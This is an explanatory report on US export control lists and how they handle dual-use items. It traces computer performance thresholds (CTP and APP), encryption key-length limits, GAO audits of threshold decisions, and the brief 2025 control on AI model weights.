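# Export control lists and AI model weights: what the record on encryption, computers and dual-use software shows

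## What an export control list does

An export control list is a government's list of the goods, software and technology that need a license before they go abroad. Most entries cover dual-use items, such as machine tools, lasers, toxins, navigation gear and computers, which have both civilian and military or security uses. The US dual-use list, the Commerce Control List, is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The State Department oversees a separate list for weapons.

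Such a list is hard to write and harder to keep current when technology changes quickly. BIS and its predecessors have struggled with computers, encryption, software for breaking into other people's systems, and AI chips. In January 2025, BIS added an entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced AI models. Weights are the learned numbers that make a model work. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule containing the entry, and it removed the entry on November 19, 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

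### What counts as an export

Shipping a crate or emailing a file abroad is an export. BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, also counts some disclosures inside the United States as exports. If an engineer in Ohio shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, the law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code, the machine-readable form in which most software reaches users, but sending object code out of the country is still an export.

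US export controls also apply abroad. A US-made computer in Germany stays subject to the EAR, so moving it to a third country is a "reexport" and may need a US license. A machine built in Germany generally comes under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran. The foreign direct product rules also cover certain items that foreign firms make with US technology, software or equipment, in many cases even if the product has no American parts.

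Some things that look like exports are outside the rules. Software and technology that someone has published, meaning made available to the public with no restriction on passing it on, generally fall outside the EAR, though encryption has special conditions. Posting on an open website counts as publishing. Sending or storing an unclassified file abroad under strong end-to-end encryption is also not an export, as long as the owner does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. But anyone who hands over the password knowing that it will release the contents needs the same authorization as for the file itself. BIS has also traditionally not counted it as an export when a foreign customer runs a program on an American server without receiving a copy, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

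### One entry, taken apart

Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. For example, 4A003 covers high-performance computers. Under the numbering scheme in BIS's regulations, the code breaks down as follows:

| Place in the code | What it stands for | In 4A003 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | One of ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace (9) | 4: computers |
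| Letter | One of five product groups: equipment (A), test and production equipment (B), materials (C), software (D), technology (E) | A: equipment |
| Next digit | The leading reason for control | 0: national security |
| Next digit | A 9 here, or in the place before, marks a control that the United States applies alone | 0: shared with other countries |
| Last digit | A running number | 3 |

The product groups let the list cover several forms of one technology. A computer is equipment, a program for designing it is software, and the know-how for building it is technology, and each can have its own entry with its own limits. Under this scheme, 4E091 was an entry for technology in the computer category that the United States applied without its allies.

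Each code refers to an entry with four parts. The heading describes the item. The license requirements section gives the reasons for control, often more than one. Entry 6A007, for example, is controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The third part lists license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export a listed item without an individual license if the exporter meets stated conditions. The last part lists the items and usually contains the control parameter, the measured property that decides whether a particular product is on the list. For computers this is Adjusted Peak Performance, a weighted measure of calculating speed. Paragraph b of 4A003 gives the threshold above which the entry applies.

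The meaning of an entry can depend heavily on a single word. The list puts many terms that the EAR define in double quotation marks, but according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a term without the marks may also have a definition. An exporter who reads an entry as ordinary English can easily misinterpret it.

### An exporter's questions

Suppose a weather institute abroad wants to buy a fast computer built by a firm in Ohio. BIS's *Part 732* gives exporters the steps for working through such a sale, in order.

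The firm first checks which agency has jurisdiction over its computer. The computer is in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR unless another agency, such as the State Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has exclusive control over it. Even if the computer is subject to the EAR, the firm may not need a license to export it, since most things subject to the EAR can go to most places without one.

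The firm then classifies the computer. It may do this itself or ask BIS, which has a duty to answer. Resellers usually ask the manufacturer for the classification number, though BIS cautions that numbers change over time. In this example, the firm calculates the computer's Adjusted Peak Performance. If the result is above the threshold in 4A003, that entry applies. A slower computer may fall under 4A994, a US-only entry with weaker controls. A product that fits no entry is labeled EAR99. If the firm misclassifies the computer and exports it without a required license, it is still liable.

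With the number in hand, the firm turns to the destination. The Commerce Country Chart is a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control along the top. An X where the institute's country meets one of the entry's reasons means that the sale needs a license. (Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are not on the grid; they have rules of their own.)

The firm must next check the buyer and the intended use, even for an EAR99 product. It may not sell to someone under a denial order, which is a ban on taking part in US exports, or supply a prohibited weapons program. If the weather institute turns out to design missiles for such a program, the firm may not sell it the computer, whatever the computer's speed. The official flow chart, reproduced in Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), applies this check to both listed and unlisted items.

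If the Country Chart requires a license, the firm can look for an exception that fits the entry, the country and the buyer. If none fits, the firm applies to BIS for a license and waits for a decision. Exceptions generally do not override the prohibitions on certain users and uses.

### Controls on items and controls on uses

The firm's problem with the missile designers shows how an end-use control differs from a list-based one. A list-based control depends on what the item is, so an exporter can often tell from a data sheet whether it applies. An end-use control can apply to any item, listed or not, because it depends on who will use the item or for what. It can stop an ordinary product from reaching a dangerous buyer without burdening other buyers. But it relies on how well the exporter knows its customers, and a customer with something to hide will try to keep the exporter from finding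 out.

Export rules often combine list-based and end-use controls. The rule that removed 4E091 also created a new end-use control on AI chips, described by Morrison Foerster. It requires a license for chips going anywhere in the world if the seller knows that they will serve a data center that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. The rule identifies the chips by their ECCNs on the control list, then adds a test of use that includes this numerical threshold. It also covers a change of use after the sale, which can't be determined from a chip's data sheet.

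BIS can also impose a license requirement more quickly by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that a particular export now needs a license. This requires no public rulemaking, but nobody else can read the rule. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS can even give such notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

### The two American lists and the 2018 act

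The State Department controls weapons through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and their list, the United States Munitions List. Their legal basis is the Arms Export Control Act. The section reproduced in TRAC's *Control of arms exports and imports* gives the President power to designate defense articles and services. An item under the State Department's exclusive control is outside the EAR, so an exporter has to know whether a product is under that control before consulting the Commerce list.

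The ITAR are stricter than the EAR, for example in how they treat deemed exports. Under the EAR, an engineer who gave up Iranian citizenship and became a Canadian counts as Canadian. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the ITAR count every citizenship a person has ever held, so showing that engineer controlled technical data is an export to both Canada and Iran. Items can also move from one list to the other, and the Commerce list's "600 series" includes items that were once on the Munitions List.

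Dual-use controls have had a less settled legal basis. Their old statute, the Export Administration Act, lapsed in 2001, and presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers. The Congressional Research Service (2018) recorded complaints that the system was too restrictive, not restrictive enough, cumbersome, obsolete and inefficient. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act*, an earlier account of the debate, divides the parties into two camps, one that wanted looser controls to promote exports and one that feared for national security.

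Congress replaced the old statute in August 2018 with the Export Control Reform Act, which supporters of tighter and looser controls can both cite. Its policy section, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows controls only after full consideration of their effect on the economy and "only to the extent necessary". The same section lists preserving American military superiority as a purpose of controls. It also calls for a regular process to identify emerging technologies that should be controlled, which is the part of the act that bears most directly on AI.

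### From CoCom to Wassenaar

When a country controls an item alone, another country usually makes the sale instead. According to a National Academies account, American officials recognized after the Second World War that controls would not protect the United States if buyers could freely get the same goods elsewhere. Talks with allies led to the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, which Western states set up in 1949 to run a common embargo against the Soviet bloc. Members kept shared lists, and one member's objection could block another's sale of a listed item. From the 1960s, American policy narrowed toward goods that could add to another country's military potential, and officials began to distinguish among communist countries by the threat each posed.

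CoCom lost its purpose when the Cold War ended, and its members dissolved it in March 1994. The Wassenaar Arrangement took over its work in 1996, with Russia as a founding member. Today 42 states agree its lists of arms and dual-use items by consensus, and each applies them through its own laws. Wassenaar is much looser than CoCom was, because no member can veto another's sale. Its lists still shape the American list. After the Wassenaar meeting of December 2015, BIS revised entries in every category of the Commerce Control List to match, and raised the performance threshold for computers as part of those changes.

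### Where model weights fit

An AI model has an architecture, which lays out the calculations to perform, and weights, the numbers used in those calculations. Training starts from more or less random weights and adjusts them step by step until the outputs improve. Developers measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations, which is around 10^26 for the largest models. The result is a file, which for a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A model is open-weight if its developer lets the public download the file, and closed-weight if the developer keeps the file on its own servers and sells access. The 2025 entry applied only to certain closed-weight models, according to the BIS rule that created it.

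A file of model weights does not fit well into any of the five product groups. It can be copied perfectly at almost no expense, like other software, and people can learn almost nothing from reading it, as with the object code that machines run. But it also contains the ability to do something difficult, which technology controls try to keep from adversaries. Controlled technology is usually know-how that one engineer has written down and another can learn, whereas weights give a user the ability without anyone learning how to do the task.

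BIS put model weights in group E, technology. This can matter in practice because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code. The choice also has odd results. Under Part 734, BIS counts technology as "released" when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A foreign engineer would learn nothing from reading a weights file, but could run the whole model with a copy and enough chips.

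### Four questions for every entry

The 2018 act authorizes export controls, and its policy section in the U.S. Code describes what makes them effective. That description provides four questions to ask about any list entry, whether it covers computers in the 1990s or model weights now.

1. **Can the government define the item?** The act asks for "a clear understanding both inside and outside the United States Government" of which items need a license. A good control parameter is one that an exporter can measure before the sale and that tracks the danger. Training compute is easy to write into a rule, but how well it tracks what a model can do is open to dispute.

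2. **Can it withhold the item?** This is the matter of controllability: whether a government can in practice keep an item from those it means to deny, given how many copies exist, how small and cheap they are, and who else makes them. A comparable item from a source outside the control is foreign availability, and the act concedes that controls by one country on widely available items are generally less effective. Weights add a further route. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another and so acquires some of its abilities without ever touching the file.

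3. **Can it detect breaches?** The act calls for monitoring, intelligence, investigation and the ability to stop unapproved transfers quickly. Customs officers can open a crate. A copied file leaves the original where it was, and its owner may never notice.

4. **Can it revise the entry in time?** The act wants an efficient process for adding and removing items regularly. BIS can place a new item in a temporary class while it decides on a permanent one, but ordinary revisions take longer. The higher computer threshold that Wassenaar members agreed in December 2015 reached the American list in September 2016, about nine months later.

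## Choosing a performance measure and revising it: computers

From August 1991, the United States controlled computers largely by how fast they could calculate. Speed seemed a good measure because weapons designers need a lot of arithmetic and manufacturers can work out a machine's speed before selling it. But a computer that is fast at one kind of arithmetic may be slow at another, so officials had to choose a formula and a threshold, then revise both as computers improved.

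The formula had to suit export clerks as well as engineers. According to BIS's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), the rating should be easy for exporters to complete, possible for government to audit and independent of software, and it should give one number for each computer. These requirements count against timing the machine on real programs, which is the most informative method. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that industry representatives also doubted that computer makers would ever agree on which test programs to use. They expected designers to find ways around any test that the government chose.

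### Composite Theoretical Performance

The first formula, Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), rates a computer from its design, without running anything on it. The rating is in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). BIS reprinted the three-step method in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced CTP for computers.

1. Find the rate R, in millions of operations per second, of each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit. A unit that can add and multiply in the same clock cycle counts as two elements.
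2. Adjust for word length (WL), the number of bits in the numbers that the element handles. The element's theoretical performance is TP = R × (1/3 + WL/96).
3. Add up the elements at a discount. The fastest counts in full, and each of the others counts for three quarters if they all share memory: CTP = TP₁ + 0.75 × (TP₂ + … + TPₙ).

The discount is steeper for elements that do not share memory. It depends on the number of elements and the speed of the links between them, and the weight falls to 0.30 or less beyond the 256th element.

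The word-length adjustment gives full credit for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific work often needs, two thirds for 32-bit and five twelfths for 8-bit. Credit per operation therefore falls more slowly than word length. A chip that can do two 32-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation gets a rating one third higher, since 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. This mattered little until makers of cheap processors added multimedia instructions, which do many short operations at once. BIS estimated that counting these operations overstated a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

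By then the formula had other faults. It rated clusters of ordinary chips too high relative to vector supercomputers, which are built to apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Some calculations required confidential design details, and even with those details experts had difficulty agreeing on the answer. GAO added that MTOPS depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and did not account for how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory.

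### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 BIS replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. A committee of industry and government experts had developed the formula, the United States and Japan had proposed it, and the Wassenaar members had accepted it in December 2005.

APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter takes each processor's peak rate R, multiplies it by a weight W and adds up the results:

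APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The weights reflect how much of its peak speed each kind of machine reached on real applications, though BIS called the 0.3 "a rough approximation". A processor that cannot do 64-bit floating-point arithmetic scores zero.

The BIS guide's worked example is an ordinary server of the time with two dual-core AMD Opteron chips. It has four processors, each running at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completing one addition and one multiplication per cycle. The table compares the server's APP with a CTP calculated from the same data, counting only the 64-bit floating-point units.

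| | CTP | APP |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of one unit | 2,600 million operations per second for each of 8 elements | 2.6 billion × 2 = 0.0052 teraflops for each of 4 processors |
| Adjustment | × 1 for 64-bit words | × 0.3 for a non-vector processor |
| Sum | 2,600 + (7 × 0.75 × 2,600) | 4 × 0.00156 |
| Rating | 16,250 MTOPS | 0.00624 WT |
| Threshold for China in early 2006 (CTP) and from April 2006 (APP) | 190,000 MTOPS | 0.75 WT |
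| Rating as a share of the threshold | 8.6% | 0.8% |

A full CTP calculation could give a higher figure, because it would also count the chips' other arithmetic units. The new formula and threshold together therefore loosened the control on this server at least tenfold. The change was about a third as large for a vector machine, because the new formula gives it three times the weight. BIS intended this difference, because it wanted to stop controlling commodity machines and concentrate on specialized ones.

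The treatment of networks had an even larger effect. If a buyer links 256 of these servers by Ethernet, the standard office network, the APP of the whole cluster is still 0.00624 WT, because the rules count only the fastest single server. A Cray XT3 supercomputer with the same number of Opteron processors (1,024), running at the same speed, rated 1.6 WT and needed a license for China, because Cray had joined the processors with a network of its own design. The Ethernet cluster would be slower on many problems, but by far less than the 256-fold difference in their ratings. The guide defends treating the two networks differently as consistent with past practice under CTP.

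### A floor and a ceiling

A formula ranks computers, but it provides no basis for setting the control threshold at any particular number. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) offered a way to choose the threshold. President Clinton had decided in 1993 to review computer controls periodically, and this Stanford study became much of the basis for the policy he announced in October 1995.

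The method rests on a few premises, which *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) tested again three years later. Some problems important to national security must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without very fast computers. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems. And the computers must have features that make control possible.

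Under these premises, the government can defend a threshold only if it lies between a floor and a ceiling. The floor, or limit of controllability, is the performance of the best computers that governments can no longer keep from a determined buyer. The ceiling is the lowest performance that the military applications of concern need. A threshold below the floor burdens exporters without stopping anyone, while one above the ceiling allows exports of computers capable of those applications.

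In 1995 the study put the floor at about 7,000 MTOPS, as GAO later summarized it, and found national security uses at about 7,000 and at or above 10,000, which left a little room for a threshold above the floor. In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers by level of concern. It set the license threshold at 10,000 MTOPS for tier 2 and at 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3, a group of 50 countries that included China, India, Israel and Russia. Military buyers in tier 3 needed a license from 2,000 MTOPS, well under the study's floor.

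GAO disputed the floor in *Export Controls*, testimony based on a September 1998 report. It noted that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3, and concluded that tier 3 countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources. The two findings may both be right, because GAO looked at rival sellers and the Stanford team looked at whether anyone could feasibly police the spread of the machines, which can be uncontrollable once thousands are in circulation even if only American firms make them.

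### When computers were scarce

The best case for computer controls comes from the Cold War. For most of that period, a powerful computer filled a room, came from one of a few Western firms and needed the maker's engineers to keep it running. The Soviet Union could not freely buy such machines, and its conduct suggests that the controls hurt because it could not easily build its own. From the late 1960s Soviet planners put much of their effort into copying IBM's System/360 line. In 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden intercepted parts of an American VAX computer on its way to the Soviet Union.

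The gap also persisted after CoCom ended. In the same 1998 testimony, GAO reported that Russia, China and India had developed their own high-performance computers, but that experts believed their capabilities were limited.

It is much harder to say how much of the Soviet lag the embargo caused. Central planning, unreliable components and the decision to copy designs that were already several years old would have slowed Soviet computing even under free trade. Slower computers didn't stop the Soviet Union from building a thermonuclear arsenal. It is fair to conclude that CoCom made good computers scarce and expensive for Soviet users, which was of some value to the Soviet Union's rivals, and that it could do so because the machines were easy to track. The politics changed after the Cold War. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) discussed controllability and cooperation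 together, and one of its co-authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Desktop chips and clusters

By the end of the 1990s ordinary chips were passing the thresholds. In 1999 Apple boasted in advertisements that the US government classed its Power Mac G4 desktop computer as a weapon. The next year Japan restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 game console out of concern that its graphics processor could help guide missiles. GAO reported that by August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor reached between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, above the level at which a Chinese military buyer had needed a license in 1996.

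Buyers could also combine such chips in clusters, in which software divides a problem among many ordinary computers on a network. The Commerce Department's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory confirmed the figure in February 2000. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30 percent to their cost. GAO printed a photograph of one cluster at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. In August 2000 the President raised the tier 3 licensing threshold for single machines to 28,000 MTOPS, which was less than half the speed of a cluster that a buyer could assemble without a license.

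A cluster is not a full substitute for a supercomputer. Livermore found that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel machines of the day. Los Alamos officials told GAO that running a cluster is harder than building one, because the staff must do by hand much of what a vendor's software would do. Some problems don't divide well among a cluster's machines. The Defense Department concluded in an October 2001 analysis that a cluster does not match a stand-alone supercomputer, while the State Department held that clustering had made effective control impossible.

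Still, buyers could by then build clusters rated faster than most military uses required. The 1998 Stanford study had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, all within the rated speed of a good cluster. At that point no threshold could pass the test. Keeping the threshold at 28,000 left buyers free to build a faster cluster, and raising it to 70,000 would have released machines for still more military uses. Officials could protect only the applications that needed more speed than a cluster could supply, or that clusters handled badly.

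In January 2002 the President raised the threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reported that computers at or below the new level met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the number on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. A year earlier, the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons program had concluded that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapons designers.

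The ceiling had never been firm, because a record that someone ran an application at 20,000 MTOPS shows what machine was available but is weak evidence of the minimum the job required. Defense officials likewise said that weapons designers use whatever computing power they have, and that more of it lets them solve harder problems sooner. On that view, extra speed always has some military value, and a threshold can only limit how much speed an adversary gets.

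### Three decades of thresholds

The table gives the performance above which a civilian buyer in a country such as China or Russia needed a license. The figures up to 2002 come mainly from GAO's reports, and those from 2006 on from BIS's rules. Until August 2000 military buyers faced lower thresholds.

| Start | Threshold | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | 195 MTOPS | Until about 1993 |
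| About 1993 | 1,500 MTOPS | About 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | Between 7,000 and 20,000 MTOPS | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Under 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 4 years 3 months |
| April 2006 | 0.75 WT | About 5 years |
| 2011 onward | Several steps, up to 29 WT | 1 to 2 years each for the first three |
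| March 2023 | 70 WT | Latest revision |

From 1993 to January 2002 the threshold rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every ten months. From 2006 to 2023 it rose 93-fold, doubling about every two and a half years. It rose faster in the first period partly because officials were catching up with the market after leaving the 1996 threshold in place for so long.

Keeping the thresholds current took frequent revisions in 2000. In March the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called, raised the tier 2 threshold to 33,000 MTOPS in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). In October it issued another rule with the same title, which raised the tier 2 threshold to 45,000 MTOPS and put the August figure for tier 3 into the regulations.

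Staff sometimes missed numbers that needed changing. In 2006, BIS acknowledged that its revisions had "repeatedly overlooked" a passage on processing license applications, which still treated computers under 500 MTOPS as a special case, following a decision of December 1993. Another threshold, for a US-only anti-terrorism control, was 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s. BIS kept this threshold and converted it to 0.00001 WT, less than 1/600 of the performance of the Opteron server described above.

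Some experts wanted the threshold to adjust automatically. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and recommended an index. GAO's experts later suggested tying the threshold to a rank on the Top500, a public list of the world's fastest computers, or to sales of mass-produced chips. An index would have spared officials the repeated rulemaking. But one official objected that a sales index would have no basis in national security, and others doubted the sales data would be reliable. No administration adopted either index.

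### Reports and waiting periods

Congress thought the thresholds were rising too easily. In November 1997 it passed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which slowed increases by requiring the President to send Congress a report justifying any higher threshold for tier 3. As BIS applied the law in 2006, the change then had to wait 60 days, and moving a country out of tier 3 took 120 days. Bulgaria did not move to tier 1 until June 2006, although it was already a member of NATO and Wassenaar.

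The act also required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a fast computer to tier 3, even if the sale needed no license. If the Defense, Energy or State Department objected in writing within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. The notification threshold moved separately and more slowly than the licensing threshold. The licensing threshold rose to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but the notification threshold stayed at 12,500 until February 2001. By then the President had raised the licensing threshold again, to 85,000.

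Another provision required officials to check on computers after delivery. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that the Chinese government dictated the schedule for these visits, and by the department's count more than 700 checks remained to be done. The United States did not know who was using many of the computers it had allowed to be exported to China, or what they were being used for.

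These rules remained in force after the formula they were written for was replaced. In 2002 the Commerce Secretary wrote that replacing MTOPS would take a change in the law, but in 2006 BIS replaced it by regulation and sent Congress the usual report. When BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the threshold to 70 WT, the statute still referred to "the composite theoretical performance level", and BIS still observed the 60 days. Wassenaar members had agreed on the new figure in December 2021, and it took effect in the United States 15 months later. Most of that delay came before the report went to Congress. The same was true of an earlier increase, which members agreed on in December 2009 and which was reported to Congress in February 2011, according to the rule quoted in Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

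### What the auditors found

The 1998 act requires each presidential report to cover the availability of comparable computers abroad, all their potential military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO reviewed the reports for years and repeatedly found that they did not fully meet these requirements.

The administration usually argued that computers below the new threshold had become "widely available" and so "uncontrollable". In testimony in 2000, GAO objected that no law or regulation defined either term, so it had no way to assess the thresholds of July 1999. The administration's report of August 2000 discussed only 22 of the 172 known military applications. It also relied on the 1998 Stanford study to play down the danger that most tier 2 and tier 3 countries would use the computers for military purposes. But that study could not settle which countries were able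 to do so, because its questions to the US national security community had "received few answers".

GAO could directly test one forecast in the report supporting the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, which was that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies that the report expected to make them and found that by May only Unisys was producing one. Some of the others had no plans to make one because of a lack of software and customers. The forecast had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying coalition had asked for the increase. Commerce had a formal procedure for assessing foreign availability but did not use it, and senior officials said they lacked the resources. There was also little evidence that the old threshold was costing exporters sales. In 2001 Commerce received 16 applications for computers at or above 85,000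 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for China.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reviewed the move to APP. The agencies had gathered plenty of data, but GAO could not tell from their records why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other figures. Since 2002 Commerce had licensed 29 computers for export with extensive conditions. Under the new threshold, 28 of them could go to countries such as China without a license or conditions.

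The Defense Department replied that listing every military application was impractical because there were too many and computing changed too fast. It added that most systems last only three to six years, so many of the exported machines were already becoming obsolete. GAO answered that a computer too old for the Pentagon might still help another country's weapons program.

GAO's evidence about how officials made decisions is strong, but its evidence about the consequences is weaker. It showed that officials skipped analysis that the law required and accepted an industry forecast that proved wrong. It did not show that any computer released by a higher threshold had advanced a foreign weapons program, which would have been hard to find out because hundreds of checks in China had not been done. In 2000 GAO called the controls ineffective because buyers could build clusters, but in 2002 it emphasized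 a different point, criticizing the administration for overlooking how hard some countries found it to build them. Both statements can be true, but they support different policies.

The audits did have one practical result. In 2000, GAO recommended that Commerce convene experts to review the measure itself. Commerce did so in 2004, and the panel agreed to replace MTOPS.

### What the 2006 formula left out

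The move to APP made the threshold easier to maintain. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications, and the 0.75 WT threshold took account of the clusters China had already built. BIS raised the threshold several more times, including in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and in an August 2014 rule, with little of the earlier controversy.

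By 2023 the threshold was following the commercial market closely. Wassenaar members agreed to raise it from 29 to 70 WT because large business servers, such as those banks and hospitals use for databases, were about to exceed the old threshold. They expected the new one to leave room for "a few years' growth". BIS estimated that the increase would not change the number of license applications. Officials were now keeping the threshold just above the floor. The published reasons for the 2023 increase do not mention what military users might need.

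APP also does not count arithmetic on short words. BIS dropped it from the formula in 2006 because it inflated the ratings of cheap chips without adding much scientific ability, but AI developers later came to rely on it. In 2022 BIS introduced a separate measure for AI chips that counts shorter words again. *Back to Bits* (Hawkins and Vuduc, 2025) attributes this reversal to the lack of any settled principle for measuring computation.

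## Setting a limit on strength: encryption key lengths

Officials had to invent a formula to control computers, but they could control encryption by the length of its key. An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret key, a string of ones and zeros called bits. Anyone without the key can try every possible one, and each extra bit doubles the number to try. From 1992 the United States used key length to decide which encryption products companies could export easily. It raised the limit from 40 bits to 56 and then, for mass-market products, to 64. In 2000 it stopped using key length to restrict most sales.

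### Why key length looked ideal

The vendor chooses a product's key length, so nobody has to estimate it. Key length was also easy to check. Under the 1992 rules, the State Department sent the vendor test data and a random key, the vendor encrypted the data with its product, and the department compared the result with the known answer. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes this "vector test".

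Key length was also directly relevant to the purpose of the control. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, and the length of a key determines how long a given machine needs to find it by trying every possible key, a method called brute-force search.

In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, built a machine that tested more than 88 billion keys per second against the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977. At that speed, a full search of n-bit keys takes 2ⁿ ÷ 88 billion seconds. The search finds the right key halfway through, on average.

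| Key length | Possible keys | Full search | Average search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12.5 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9.5 days | 4.7 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 6.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^20 years | 6 × 10^19 years |

The machine worked only on DES, so the other rows assume a machine of the same speed built for another cipher. EFF was somewhat lucky in its public test, finding the key in 56 hours after trying what Microsoft's *Symmetric Key Length* puts at about 25 percent of the possibilities. A full search of 128-bit keys at that speed would take about nine billion times the age of the universe. Even if computers doubled in speed every 18 months, it would be 108 years before they could search 128-bit keys as quickly as EFF's machine searched 56-bit ones.

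Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, pointed out that encrypting with 128-bit keys typically takes little more computing than with 40-bit keys. A programmer who could write 40-bit encryption could usually write a 128-bit version as well, whereas a manufacturer just under the computer threshold needed better hardware to go far beyond it.

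Key length is also only an upper bound on strength, because a cipher may have a flaw that allows a shortcut, or a product may handle its keys badly. The National Research Council committee found a Danish product that used DES with a key of eight typed characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters had 26⁸ possible keys, fewer than 2³⁸, so this nominally 56-bit product gave less protection than a well-made 40-bit one.

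For these reasons the American rules set more than one limit. Products also need a way to exchange keys, and attackers have known shortcuts against the public-key methods that do this, so those methods need keys at least ten times as long for the same protection. The 1992 rules therefore set a second limit, of 512 bits, for key exchange. They also barred products from encrypting the same data with two ciphers in turn and from letting users alter the encryption, since users could have used either feature to get around the 40-bit limit.

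### The 40-bit allowance

Until 1983 every export of encryption needed an individual license from the State Department, which controlled it as a munition. According to the National Research Council, the controls had two main purposes by the 1990s. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they could not stop it forever. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were developing.

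The government made exceptions as civilian uses grew. Products made only for banking could have keys of any length, and by 1990 products that only checked a user's identity had moved to the Commerce Department's list. But makers of ordinary office software could not easily apply for a license for each sale, because they sold about half their products abroad, often to buyers they would never meet. They preferred Commerce to the State Department because Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign firms sold something equivalent, while State had no deadline and could ignore foreign availability.

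In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that let mass-market programs move to the Commerce list if they used 40-bit keys with RC2 or RC4, two ciphers from RSA Data Security. The committee looked for an analytical basis for the 40-bit figure, found none, and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The State Department published the detailed conditions in a newsletter rather than the Federal Register, and could change them without asking for public comment.

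The limit also weakened encryption inside the United States, where the law allowed any strength. Netscape sold a boxed version of its web browser with strong encryption, but it limited the free download to 40-bit keys because foreigners could get it. Most American users took the download. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module that Americans could replace, though many would not.

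The rules affected even products with no encryption. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, claimed control over software that let users plug in encryption, although the regulations did not mention such software. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all its encryption code to avoid the rules.

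### The breaking of 40-bit keys

In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found the 40-bit key to a message sent with Netscape's browser. The search took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer.

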